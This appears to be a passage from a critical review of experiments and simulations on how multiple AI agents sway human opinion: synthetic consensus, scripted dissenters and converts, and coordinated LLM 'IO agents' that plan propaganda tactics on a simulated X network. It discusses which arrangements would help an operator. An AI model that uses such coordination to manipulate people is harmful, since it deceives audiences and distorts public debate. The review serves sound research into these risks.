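An experiment with about 30 people per group can reliably detect only large effects. With answers as varied as these, it has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.63 points and would usually miss one of 0.3 points. To detect a 0.3-point difference as reliably, the team would have needed about 140 people per group. Some comparisons found no significant difference between five agents and one, but with groups this small, that is weak evidence that the two had the same effect.

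The number of tests is another problem. The team compared the groups on four outcomes (opinion change, extremity, normative influence and informational influence), with four comparisons for each, split by topic and by whether the agents agreed or disagreed. Seven of these 16 tests were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. However, the four comparisons for each outcome reuse the same answers, so they don't count as separate confirmations. The smallest p-value is about 0.006, and a strict correction for 16 tests would require 0.003, so none of the seven results would remain significant. The number of agents probably affected something, but no single result is secure.

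The extremity finding is particularly hard to interpret. The effect of five agents differed significantly from that of three but not from that of one (p = 0.096), and three agents had a smaller effect than one. If each extra agreeing voice hardened people's opinions, the effect of three agents should have fallen between the other two. The three-agent group may just have scored low by chance.

The finding is also hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. When a person starts on the agents' side and stays there, ΔO and ΔP are equal, as in the woman's move from 4.5 to 5.0. With agreeing agents, the two measures should therefore nearly match. But Song and colleagues report a significant difference between the groups in extremity and no significant difference in movement towards the agents (F = 0.62, p = 0.54). If nobody had crossed the midpoint, the published means and standard deviations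 for extremity would imply an F of about 5.6 for both measures.

One possible explanation is that a fair number of people crossed the midpoint, away from agents who agreed with them. Part of the rise in extremity would then come from people who had switched sides. The team may also have used something other than this score to decide which side people were on, or one of the results may contain an error. The raw data could show which explanation is right. Until they are checked, the experiment is poor evidence that agreeing agents polarise people, even in the narrow sense of making their views more extreme.

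Some of the differences between groups may also reflect age. The people who met five agents were 32 on average, while the averages in the other two groups were between 38 and 39. In the five-agent group, each additional year of age was associated with 0.035 points less normative influence on the topic of self-driving cars. If that slope held for everyone, the age gap would account for about 0.23 of the 0.70 points by which normative influence on that topic was higher with five agents than with one, or a third of the difference. The team found no such trend in the other groups, so this estimate is rough. On the topic of video games, younger people in the three-agent group also changed their opinions more.

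Age cannot explain why three agents persuaded people better than one, because those two groups were almost exactly the same age. But the people who met one agent scored 5.87 out of 7 on statements such as "I don't give in to others easily", compared with 5.37 for those who met three and 5.25 for those who met five. The difference across the three groups was not significant (p = 0.10), and the team left all such background variables out of its later analyses. In groups this small, though, an imbalance can affect the results without being significant, and this one would make a single agent look less persuasive than it was.

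### Did five agents provoke resistance?

Song and colleagues report a significant difference in persuasion between one agent and three, but not between three and five. They suggest that five agents felt so one-sided that people resisted them, which would be a case of reactance. NUS Computing goes beyond this evidence by presenting it to the public as a finding that influence "dropped" when five agents disagreed and that people resisted changing their minds.

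The team also counted the people who moved away from the agents' position: 12 of 30 with five agents and 7 of 33 with three. The paper reports the first figure as 30%, but it is 40%. Even at 40%, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The paper doesn't make the same comparison with a single agent. People in that group also moved away on average, even though one agent could not have made them feel outnumbered.

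The participants' remarks are better evidence. Several of those whose opinions moved away from the position of five agents complained of being ganged up on or suspected that the agents "all had an agenda". But people who keep their opinion for other reasons may also describe the opposition this way afterwards. Song and colleagues did not measure reactance and recommend that future studies do so. Those studies could start with a questionnaire on anger and perceived threats to freedom. They could also test more group sizes, since one, three and five are too few to locate a peak.

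The figures for normative influence also contain an error. The paper gives the same averages and standard deviations for agreeing and disagreeing agents: 3.750 (1.015) with five agents and 2.935 (1.138) with one. The test statistics for the two cases differ, so the underlying answers must differ too.

The other figures confirm that something is wrong. Every participant discussed both topics, one with agreeing agents and one with disagreeing agents, so each group's two topic averages must have the same total as its two stance averages. But with five agents the totals are 7.550 for the topics and 7.500 for the stances, and with one agent they are 6.048 and 5.870. If the topic figures are right and the repeated pair is correct for one of the stances, the averages for the other should be about 3.80 with five agents and 3.11 with one. The gap for that stance would then be 0.69 points instead of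 0.82, so the mistake probably makes little difference to the conclusion.

### Other subjects and larger samples

The same team found a clearer advantage for five agents when the subject was art. In *The More, the Stronger?*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) had people discuss two paintings with either one or five AI agents. Opinions moved significantly further towards the agents' position when there were five. This makes it less plausible that five agents are generally too many, but the study had no three-agent group, so it cannot show whether three would have moved opinions further still. Most people have less at stake in their opinion of an unfamiliar painting than in their views on regulation, and may not mind being outnumbered. The team says the effect may depend on people's prior beliefs, whether the AI comments seem inauthentic, and how well human and AI preferences match.

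Nobody outside the team seems to have repeated either experiment. Tsuchiya and Baba, at the University of Tokyo, ran the closest independent test, reported in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). They gave 260 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AI advisers on questions with a correct answer. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. For each question, participants made a prediction, read the advice and the reasons for it, and then gave a final answer.

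More advisers did not reliably make people more likely to change their answers. The table shows how often people switched to the advisers' answer (or the majority's, if the advisers were split) after first giving a different one.

| Prediction | One adviser | Three advisers | Five advisers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 54% | 64% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 40% | 40% |
| Dating | 43% | 45% | 40% |

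None of these differences is significant. Three advisers improved accuracy over one on income (from about 71% to 74%) and dating (from 64% to 68%), but five did not significantly improve it over one. Each adviser gave its own explanation, so people with more advisers also read more arguments, yet their reliance barely changed. However, with 26 to 32 people in each group, Tsuchiya and Baba could have missed a moderate effect, just as Song and colleagues could.

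Tsuchiya and Baba found little sign of the pressure that the Singapore participants described. On a scale from 0 to 6, people's average ratings of how pushy the AI felt were between 1.1 and 1.6, and they did not rise with the number of advisers. In a second study, they gave three advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone, but this did not increase reliance or average pressure either. A human appearance therefore seems unlikely to be enough to make several AI agents feel like a group. The Singapore agents also talked to one another and took sides in a debate, which may have made people feel left out. The subject matter may also explain the difference, since few people feel attached to a guess about a stranger's income.

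Tsuchiya and Baba disagree with Song and colleagues about informational influence. They argue that people treated agreement among the advisers as a sign of correctness, and call this a counterexample to the Singapore result. Their evidence is that people followed unanimous advisers more than divided ones, and that some participants wrote that the majority seemed more likely to be right. They also found that people who thought the AI more intelligent switched more often, but only in two of the nine groups.

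Differences between the experiments make the two results easier to reconcile. The Tokyo advisers were separate statistical models, each right 70% of the time but wrong on different cases, so their agreement was evidence that they were right, and it was sensible to follow them when they all agreed. The Singapore agents shared a script, and the questions they debated were partly matters of value.

However, people do not always make this distinction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), agreement between parts of an AI system's advice made people rely on it more, even though the agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct. The paper also cites research in which people took matching answers from linked sources as separate confirmations, despite instructions to count only sources that were independent of each other. The null result in Singapore therefore offers little reassurance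 about informational influence, especially on factual questions.

### When the share of agents in a group varies

AI personas in an online forum usually mix with people instead of surrounding one person. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, varied the share of AI agents in each group from zero to 75%. In each of 40 rounds, a computer paired the members of a group at random and showed them the same abstract shape. Both partners described it, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. Over time, groups tended to settle on a common way of describing the shape. Partners were anonymous, so people had to guess whether their partner was an AI agent.

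| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions, compared with a human-only group |
| --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | About 4% higher |

A few agents helped people to agree, largely by adapting to them. When agents made up a third or a half of the group, they and the people favoured different descriptions, and agreement fell. At three quarters, the group agreed again, but on the agents' kind of description, which listed triangles and squares where people had seen a sitting rabbit. From a third upwards, people moved further towards the agents' language than the agents moved towards theirs.

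No operator had told these agents to push a particular description. They had similar habits because they came from the same model. Even before the game began, their descriptions resembled one another more than people's did, and they also changed less from round to round. People at first resisted wording from partners they took to be AI, but adopted it as it became more common in the group. In groups where a third of the members were agents, when Chen and colleagues told the agents to hold more firmly to their own descriptions, the agents had more influence over the concepts the group used, but the group agreed less.

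This supports the idea that the effect of adding agents can change direction as their number grows, so a linear extrapolation from one and three agents to a thousand could be wrong. But the participants were trying to coordinate and scored better when they matched their partners. They also had no convictions about the shape to defend, so their adoption of the agents' words is only weak evidence about whether they would adopt the agents' politics.

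### What the Singapore design isolates

The comparison between one agent and several rules out two common explanations for a crowd's influence, because the larger groups did not have more arguments and did not pose as human. Participants tended to recognise that the responses were scripted, and some still felt excluded. The remaining explanation is the larger number of visible speakers, so the experiment comes close to matched exposure.

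The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of agents, because other things changed too. In the larger groups, the agents praised one another's points, with lines such as "I couldn't agree with Cody more", which a single agent cannot do. The host also drew attention to their agreement. The extra influence may come from hearing several voices, from watching them back each other up, or from being told that everyone else agrees. To separate these, researchers could run one version in which three agents never refer to one another and another in which the host says nothing about agreement. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) concludes that adding agents is not enough for persuasion and that their roles and behaviour matter.

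Disclosure also limits how far the result applies to hidden campaigns. People who take five personas for five independent citizens may treat their agreement as evidence, which would add to the pressure that Song and colleagues observed. But a forum has no host to point out that everyone else agrees, and people can leave at any time. Undisclosed personas could therefore have a stronger or weaker effect than the experiment found.

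Participants gave their final opinions in a survey, away from the discussion, so politeness alone does not explain the shifts, as it may have explained some of the spoken answers in Asch's experiments. But the survey took place in the same session, and the team did not contact participants again. The team also chose fairly neutral topics and noted that people may respond differently on politics, where opinions are stronger. No study that varies the number of agents has yet combined a contested political question, hundreds of people per group and a follow-up weeks later.

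In one part of *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one open conversation with an AI assistant moved 1,406 people an average of 0.49 points on a five-point scale, against their initial view. Three scripted agents moved people in Singapore about as far on a six-point scale, while a single agent with the same script had no effect. Extra agents may matter most when the arguments are weak, so an operator with a persuasive model may gain little from adding more. An experiment could test this by comparing one, three and five agents with the full abilities of a current model.

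## Experiments that vary how AI agents agree and disagree

The agents in the Singapore experiments took the same side from start to finish. An operator could instead, for example, plant a single dissenter or have some personas start on the user's side and then change their minds. Other researchers have tested arrangements like these, mostly keeping the number of agents fixed.

The earliest experiments used robots. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated Asch's line test with three small humanoid robots in place of his accomplices. Sixty adults, in three groups of 20, judged the lines alone, with three human accomplices or with the robots. The human accomplices made them less accurate and the robots did not, although the study could have missed a modest effect with groups that small. When the robots gave a wrong answer, children aged seven to nine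 made more mistakes than children working alone, and 74% of those mistakes matched the robots' answers. The children may have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots.

Adults may resist pressure from robots when judging lines because the task is easy. In the research that Tsuchiya and Baba review, people conform less to robots than to humans on simple perceptual tasks, but robots have more influence when the answer is uncertain, such as when people guess someone's emotions.

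### Three opponents or one

In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) put 127 adults from Britain and the United States into a group chat with three agents, all running on GPT-4o. Each person discussed one factual claim, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family, and one question of value, such as whether restaurant customers must always leave a tip. They rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100, at the start and after each of four rounds.

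For 41 people, all three agents opposed their initial view throughout. For 43, one agent opposed it and two supported it. The other 43 also began with one opponent and two supporters, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

Lee and Lee measured the size and direction of each change. If one person moves 20 points towards the opposing agents and another moves 20 points further into their own view, the average size of change is 20 points but the net movement is zero. The table gives averages over the four rounds, calculated from the regression coefficients in the paper. A negative figure means people moved, on average, further into their original view.

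| Question | Agents | Size of opinion change | Net movement away from first view | Rise in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | Three opponents | 31 | 12 | 16 |
| Factual | One steady dissenter | 24 | 13 | 10 |
| Factual | Dissent that spreads | 18 | 3 | 20 |
| Value | Three opponents | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Value | One steady dissenter | 11 | −2 | 8 |
| Value | Dissent that spreads | 11 | −5 | 9 |

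On questions of value, the three arrangements did not differ reliably in their effect on opinion or confidence. On factual claims, three opponents changed opinion the most. The change was significantly larger than with spreading dissent after every round, and significantly larger than with a steady dissenter after the third and fourth rounds.

However, many of those changes were away from the agents' position. Of the 31 points, about 22 were towards the three opponents and nearly 10 were away from them. With one steady dissenter, the figures were about 18 and 5. Unanimity therefore increased movement away from the agents slightly more than movement towards them, and the net movement was almost the same. An operator who wanted people to adopt a particular view would have gained nothing here by turning the two supporters into opponents, although with about 40 people per group, the experiment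 could easily have missed a true difference of 10 points.

On a factual claim, 46% of people crossed to the other side at some point when all three agents opposed them, compared with 26% when there was a steady dissenter, but this difference could also be due to chance. No one in the experiment answered without agents, so some people may have shifted just because they reconsidered whether koalas are bears. The statistical models also do not account for whether a person's first answer was right, although someone who began by thinking that koalas are bears and then gave way to the agents ended up better informed.

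Tsuchiya and Baba found a much stronger effect of unanimity. Among people with three AI advisers, they compared cases where all three agreed with cases where the advisers split two to one.

| Prediction | Switched to a unanimous panel's answer | Switched to the majority of a split panel | Kept a correct answer against a wrong unanimous panel | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
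| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

Participants changed their answers about half as often when one adviser dissented, much as Asch's students conformed less when they had a single ally. But the researchers did not control when the advisers agreed. The advisers probably agreed more often on clear-cut cases, where people who had first answered differently may have been less sure. Part of the effect may therefore come from the cases rather than from the advisers' agreement. The two experiments also define dissent differently. Tsuchiya and Baba's dissenter sided with the participant against a majority, while Lee and Lee's was the participant's only opponent. Lee and Lee did not test two opponents and one ally, which would be the closest match to Asch.

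### When supporters change sides

By the end of the factual discussions, people who had watched dissent spread had gained about 14 points more confidence than people who had faced a steady dissenter. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual convergence can feel like accumulating evidence. But the two groups had exactly the same experience until the third round, when agents began to change sides, and the gap was already about 11 points after the second. Only the remaining 3 or 4 points could be an effect of the conversions.

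The changes in opinion support the idea slightly better. Between the second and fourth rounds, people in the group with spreading dissent moved about 9 points towards the dissenters' view, while people with a steady dissenter moved less than 1 point. We would expect this difference if the conversions were persuasive, but Lee and Lee found no reliable change in net movement over time, so it may be due to chance.

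The same event could reassure one participant and alarm another, as their written comments show. One wrote, "When others started joining the minority, I felt I must have missed something." Another said that as more agents adopted the minority's data, "it finally clicked". These participants treated each conversion as the result of a fresh look at the evidence. That would be reasonable with independent people, who presumably have a reason when they give up a position. Other participants saw agents that had supported them switch abruptly, without a convincing explanation, and suspected bandwagoning or orchestration. They were right, because the software changed the agents' instructions on schedule, regardless of what anyone had said.

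The comments also suggest why some participants became more committed to their original view. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes participants who found the agents repetitive, unresponsive or scripted, inferred that the pressure was coordinated, and held their view more firmly. This fits reactance, though the experiment did not measure it. Other participants checked the agents' claims and became surer of their own answer. On a factual question this may be good judgement, since some of them were right to begin with.

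On both factual and value questions, about 17% of people who faced three opponents only moved further in the direction they already leaned. On value questions, 42% did so in both of the groups that began with two supporters. Supporters may therefore harden opinions more often than opponents do, as theories of group polarisation predict.

The same paper says that a majority consensus "inflates confidence", but that claim is based on how much people's confidence changed, whether it rose or fell. The rise in confidence did not differ reliably between people with three opponents and those in either of the other groups.

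### A companion that comes round

Someone who changes their mind may be more persuasive if they start out sharing the listener's doubts. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), Rikuo Sasaki and Michimasa Inaba had an AI agent try to persuade 480 people in Japan to eat more regular or better balanced meals. A quarter of them talked to this agent alone. For the rest, a second agent called Yuu joined the conversation, and the first agent tried to persuade it too. Yuu objected for the first two turns. In two groups it accepted the advice in the third turn, and in another it never did.

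The group with the unconvinced Yuu and one of the groups with a persuaded Yuu first had a friendly five-turn chat with it about exercise, sleep or cleaning. People answered a five-point question about their eating habits before the session and a matching question about how they would like to eat after it. The outcome was the difference between the two answers.

After a friendly chat, attitudes changed by 0.625 points more when Yuu was persuaded than when it stayed unconvinced. When Yuu was persuaded, a chat beforehand increased the change by 0.425 points. An unconvinced Yuu reduced the change by 0.358 points compared with the persuader alone. All three differences are significant.

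| Companion | Attitude change compared with the persuader alone | Significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chats first, then comes round | 0.27 higher | No |
| Comes round, no chat | 0.16 lower | No |
| Chats first, stays unconvinced | 0.36 lower | Yes |

The title is therefore a little misleading. Adding a companion that gave way did not significantly improve on one persuader alone, while adding one that refused clearly made persuasion harder. As in Asch's experiments, the most dependable effect came from having an ally who also doubted. An operator might gain more by keeping sceptics out of a conversation than by filling it with converts, but keeping them out is much harder in an open forum than in a private chat.

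Sasaki and Inaba also asked people to rate, after the conversation, how far they had accepted the advice at each turn. In both groups where Yuu came to agree, the ratings jumped when it did so, between the second and third turns. This is their best evidence on timing, but it has two weaknesses. People already knew that Yuu had changed its mind when they gave the ratings. Their ratings also started lower than those of people who talked to the persuader alone, apparently because Yuu's early objections had put them off, so part of the jump was catching up.

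Sasaki and Inaba suggest that the friendly chat may have worked by building trust in Yuu. But they did not test an unconvinced companion without the chat, so their experiment cannot show whether friendliness also made Yuu's refusal more damaging.

### Three regimes in a mixed group

In the shape-description game of Chen and colleagues, a few AI agents helped a group agree, but agents disrupted agreement when they made up a third or a half of the group. When they made up three quarters, the group agreed again, and the agents determined what it agreed on. With eight agents in a group of 24, the agents had more influence per head than people on the shared vocabulary, but people still had more influence on the underlying ideas. With 18 agents and six people, every idea that lasted had come from the agents.

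In a questionnaire afterwards, people in the group with 18 agents agreed with the final description less than people in the group with three agents did. Since they were paid for matching, they had a reason to adopt wording they didn't like. This is a case of people publicly agreeing to something they didn't privately endorse, at least about how to describe a shape.

The percentages at which groups shift from one regime to another are much less certain. Chen and colleagues ran only one group of 24 for each share of agents. Members of a group kept influencing one another, so each group is a single observation of how agreement develops, however many descriptions it produces. Another group with the same share might have settled on something else. When the team repeated the one-third condition with a weaker model, whose descriptions were less consistent from round to round, the group agreed as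 strongly as the one with 18 agents had. The number of agents in a community is therefore not enough to predict their effect.

### One accurate bot

AI influence can also make people better informed. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) built a bot that always took the accurate side. Around the 2024 US presidential election, they asked 1,265 people to rate how much they believed true and false political statements on subjects such as immigration and inflation. Participants then read three other answers and could revise their own.

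In the control group, all three answers came from other participants. In the treatment group, one came from the bot, which drew on news articles and tailored its sources and style to each reader. Everyone therefore saw the same number of answers. On a five-point scale, beliefs moved 0.35 points towards the truth with the bot and 0.10 points without it. (One table in the paper has the two labels the wrong way round.)

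The bot had the correct answer and could cite the press, so it may have had better arguments than the participant it replaced. It may even have drawn the two sides of a question closer together, although Proma and colleagues did not report group divergence. They point out that a malicious bot of the same design could plausibly spread false beliefs.

The team also reports that 70% of participants in the treatment group chose to follow the bot at least once. Participants had to follow three of six accounts in each of three rounds, so 88% would have followed the bot at least once if they had chosen at random each time. A better sign of the bot's appeal is that 38% followed it in all three rounds, compared with the 13% expected from random choices. Even this comparison overstates its appeal, because people kept following an account unless they dropped it.

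People who met the bot also went on to follow other participants with more accurate beliefs. The accounts they followed scored 1.55 on average, against 2.02 in the control group, on a scale where 0 is fully accurate and 4 is fully wrong. To keep the bot from distorting the comparison, the team dropped the most accurate account each person followed. But this removes a real participant from the control group's averages, while people who followed the bot lose only the bot. For example, if someone in the control group follows three people who score 1, 2 and 3, dropping the best leaves an average of 2.5. Someone who follows the bot and two people who score 1 and 3 is left with an average of 2. The gap would appear even if both groups chose people in the same way, so the experiment is weak evidence that the bot changed whom people listened to, though it is good evidence that the bot changed beliefs.

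### Whether the voices seem independent

Lee and Lee's participants often wondered whether the agents were really separate. One person who faced three opponents thought the agreement "looked coordinated or scripted" and asked why nobody raised a counterpoint. Some people with two supporters and one dissenter dismissed the supporters as "yes-men" and thought the dissenter was more independent. They were more willing to listen to the dissenter when it offered details they could check. The same model produced all three voices, so the dissenter was no more independent than the others.

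People with a steady dissenter also rated their agents as more trustworthy, useful and competent than people with three opponents did. Lee and Lee attribute this to the dissenter, but the ratings are averages that include two agents who agreed with the participant. Participants rated the dissenter slightly lower than the other two agents, though the difference was not significant. People may think better of agents that agree with them.

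AI agents can still influence people who suspect they are artificial. In Chen and colleagues' game, people generally resisted wording from partners they took to be AI, but in the group with 18 agents they preferred it, although this result comes from only six people. In the belief-accuracy experiment, beliefs moved towards the bot's position even though 51% of the treatment group said afterwards that they had felt they were interacting with bots, compared with 22% of the control group.

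None of these experiments randomly varied how independent the agents appeared, so all this evidence on independence comes from people's comments and guesses. Researchers could show everyone the same conversation and tell a randomly chosen half that one script controls all the agents. If agreement persuades people mainly because they treat it as evidence, that half should change their opinions less. If it persuades them because they feel uncomfortable being outnumbered, telling them about the script might make little difference.

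### What a short session leaves out

Lee and Lee chose value questions on which people were unlikely to hold extreme opinions, and each discussion lasted about 11 minutes. The small shifts in opinion they found could mean that AI agents have little power over people's values, or that four rounds of chat about tipping give people little reason to reconsider. Either way, the results are weak evidence about topics such as abortion or immigration, where friends, a political party and years of argument may reinforce people's views.

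Paid participants are also more attentive than most people are online. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had to identify which details each adviser had stressed before they could continue, and those in Proma and colleagues' study had to react to every answer and follow three accounts. People scrolling through a forum may not notice that five accounts agree, let alone that one has changed its position. But they may also meet the same personas every day for months, which could build more trust than a five-turn chat with Yuu, or give them more chances to notice that the personas are scripted.

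In each experiment, the researchers took their final measurements before the session ended. Lee and Lee interpret some of the movement towards the lone dissenter as an early sign of what Moscovici called conversion, a lasting private change of mind, but acknowledge they cannot confirm that the change lasts. Sasaki and Inaba recorded how people said they wanted to eat, not what they ate. None of the researchers measured affective polarisation.

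## Simulations with populations of AI agents

Group experiments with people have been small and short. To study larger campaigns without exposing anyone to them, researchers build artificial populations in which AI agents take the roles of both the campaigners and their audience.

Each agent is usually a language model with a persona, such as a retired nurse who is sceptical of the claim under discussion. In every round, the program shows the agent a feed of other agents' posts, and the agent posts, replies, shares something or stays silent. The program then records the agent's opinion and uses the new posts to build the next round's feeds. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) is about chatbots that people consult rather than coordinated AI personas. Its agents exchange ratings and short reasons for seven rounds and remember only their last four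 exchanges.

When the language model reads posts and responds to them, it also determines how much weight each voice gets, which mathematical models of opinion leave unspecified. But a person might give the same voice more or less weight.

Simulations are better evidence about whether AI agents can coordinate than about whether they would change people's opinions. An operator would use agents much like the simulated ones, so researchers can observe their coordination directly in a simulation, but the simulated audience is only a stand-in for people.

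### Ten campaign agents among fifty

Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026), from the University of Southern California (USC) and two other universities, studied coordination among 50 AI agents on a simulated network modelled on X in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. All the agents ran on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaign agents, termed "IO agents" (for information operations) in the paper. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts. Half of these users sympathised with the campaign's message and half opposed it. The campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The candidate was fictitious, according to Ballon (2026) in the university's announcement, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*.

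The team compared three versions of the campaign, running each ten times for 50 rounds. In the first, the campaign agents knew their goal but not who else shared it. In the second, they also had a list of their teammates. In the third, they also met privately every five rounds to review how their posts had done and propose tactics. A separate AI agent compiled the five most popular proposals.

| Measure | Goal only | Goal and teammates | With strategy sessions | Ordinary agents |
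| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 83% | 96% | 95% | – |
| Campaign agents' comments that went to teammates | 47% | 64% | 73% | – |
| Share of possible links within the group that formed | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Similarity of the group's posts (1 = identical) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Overlap in what the group re-shared (1 = identical) | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

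The campaign agents favoured one another even when they did not know who their teammates were, with 83% of their re-shares going to teammates. Each agent had nine teammates among the 49 other accounts, so re-sharing at random from equally active accounts would have produced a figure of about 18%. A shared goal could explain the difference, because an agent looking for posts that support the candidate will mostly find those of its teammates.

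The paper claims that "simply revealing" to agents who shares their goal produces nearly as much coordination as joint planning. But the instructions in its appendix also ordered the agents to coordinate actively with the listed accounts and described coordination as "not optional". The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of knowing one's teammates from the effect of being ordered to work with them.

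The claim also fits some measures better than others. Agents that had only a list of teammates re-shared one another's posts as often as agents that also held strategy sessions. But most of the increase in the similarity of their posts, and in the overlap of what they re-shared, appeared only when agents held the sessions.

The version with strategy sessions resembles adaptive multi-agent campaigning, the third of the four levels that Schroeder and colleagues describe, because its agents revised their tactics in response to engagement without human intervention. The pattern was similar with 500 agents, 100 of them on the campaign's side. Smaller language models did worse, and their agents often failed to write relevant campaign posts.

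The effect on the ordinary agents is less clear. They re-shared each campaign post 0.75 times on average in the first version, 1.02 times in the second and 1.19 times in the third. They did not comment on the posts more often, and the campaign's audience did not become more diverse. The share of original posts with the hashtag rose from 42% to 47% and then 54%. However, these figures appear to include the campaign agents' own posts, and the 42% has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

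The paper's hashtag figures probably come from three runs, not the ten it reports. They are identical, including the standard deviations, to those in the preprint by Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), which had only three runs. The preprint also notes that an agent can use a hashtag without endorsing the campaign.

The team did not report whether any ordinary agent changed its opinion of the candidate. In Ballon's announcement, Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, warns that such campaigns could change people's beliefs and divide them, but notes that the study was only a simulation.

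### Four accounts with the reach of one

Coordination could increase a campaign's influence by getting its posts re-shared to more people, even if a crowd is no more persuasive than one account. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, August 2026) reports a test that holds reach constant.

In each trial, 12 ordinary agents discussed a question of platform policy, such as whether to label AI-made content. They began evenly spread between strong support and strong opposition. The discussion lasted six rounds. In trials with a campaign, each agent saw five posts per round from the second round on, four by other ordinary agents and one by the campaign. The 12 agents therefore saw campaign posts 60 times over those five rounds, which the researchers call 60 adversarial impressions. All 60 came from a single account in some trials and from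 four accounts in others, each writing its own version of the same argument.

Usman and Williamson used seven open-weight models, four policy questions and four random starting points, which makes 112 combinations. They ran each combination once with a single campaign account, once with four, and twice without a campaign, for 448 trials. The comparison between one account and four uses 224 of these trials, in 112 matched pairs.

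They scored opinions from −3 to +3 and measured how far the average opinion moved towards the campaign's side. If it moved 0.20 points with one account and 0.25 with four, for example, the advantage of four accounts would be +0.05. The actual results were:

| Models | Matched pairs | Advantage of four accounts | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four core models | 64 | +0.057 | −0.009 to +0.125 |
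| Three larger models | 48 | −0.040 | −0.113 to +0.035 |

Both intervals include zero, and the two estimates have opposite signs. Before seeing the results, Usman and Williamson decided to count an advantage as general only if it appeared overall, in at least three of the four core models and on at least two thirds of the topics. Among the core models, it appeared in three of the four but on only two of the four topics. The upper limit of 0.125 points is about 2% of the scale's range, so a large average advantage is unlikely in this set-up.

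This matched exposure separates the effect of the number of accounts from the effect of reach. If each of the four accounts had reached every agent in every round, the agents would have seen 240 campaign posts instead of 60, and any extra shift in opinion could have come from repetition.

Usman and Williamson stress that this does not mean coordination is harmless. Operators add accounts partly to gain the reach that the test held constant. They can also use different arguments for different groups, place accounts where they connect communities, or exploit people's loyalty to a group. If the re-share figures from the USC simulation are right, better coordination increases reach, which would make a campaign more influential even if four accounts were no more convincing than one.

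The test also left out the situation people fear most, in which several coordinated accounts visibly agree with one another. Each agent saw only one campaign post per round, so it never saw two of the four campaign accounts side by side, and ordinary posts always outnumbered campaign posts by four to one. In the Singapore experiment, by contrast, three agents supported one another in front of the participant. Usman and Williamson's result is evidence about spreading a message across accounts, but it provides little evidence about synthetic consensus.

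The paper also does not report how far either kind of campaign moved opinions compared with an ordinary feed, only how the two compared with each other. If a single account barely influenced the agents, four accounts with the same reach might have had little effect for reasons unrelated to their number.

### Populations that change on their own

Simulated opinions also change without a campaign. In Usman and Williamson's trials, agents that saw a feed of ordinary posts ended up using slightly more similar words than agents that saw no posts. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026) examined this kind of drift on eight claims, ranging from false to well supported. One campaign agent argued for each claim and another argued against it, with equal message budgets. For comparison, the researchers also ran the same populations with only one campaign and with none.

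On some claims, drift accounted for a sizeable part of the campaign's apparent effect. After Nasim and Fay subtracted the drift, the direction opinions moved depended more on how well the evidence supported the claim than on which side was campaigning. Some campaign agents did not argue their assigned position, particularly when it conflicted with established evidence. These agents probably make a false claim look harder to spread than it would be among people, or with a model that an operator had adapted to spread it.

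The drift also makes any finding about polarisation harder to interpret. Populations without a campaign consistently lost diversity of opinion. In networks of two opposed communities, campaigns mainly narrowed the difference between the communities. Many people fear the opposite, but the narrowing may be due more to the tendency of language models to agree than to the campaigns.

Nasim and Fay let agents choose their own starting opinions in a pilot, but every agent hedged and scored zero, so the researchers had to assign opinions instead.

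### Beliefs that follow a formula

In IO Factory, a simulator that Olejnik and Schroeder built with colleagues, language models write the agents' posts and choose their actions, but a fixed rule determines how far beliefs shift among the audience, whom the team calls civilians. A campaign goes through ten phases, from studying the population to evaluating the results, and an AI manager privately guides the campaign agents.

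For the main comparisons, the team simulated 10,000 civilians with and without 1,000 campaign agents, and repeated this 13 times. It also completed a run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign agents, but only to show that the software could handle that many.

Each civilian has a number from 0 to 10 for a belief such as trust in public institutions. When the civilian encounters a post, another language model judges the post's relevance, direction and persuasiveness. The number then changes by

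Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

where p is how persuasive the post is, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, and u is how readily this civilian changes. The factor r shrinks when the civilian sees the same item again, λ sets how fast this particular belief can change, d is the direction of the post, and γ is the judging model's confidence.

Suppose a post against public institutions has p = 0.6, τ = 0.5, λ = 0.1, γ = 0.8 and d = −1, and that u and r are both 1. The civilian's trust falls by 0.024, from 6 to 5.976. If the researchers had set τ to 0.25, it would have fallen by 0.012. How far the simulated belief moves depends entirely on the settings. A person might ignore the post, remember it a month later or react against it, and researchers can only find out which by studying people.

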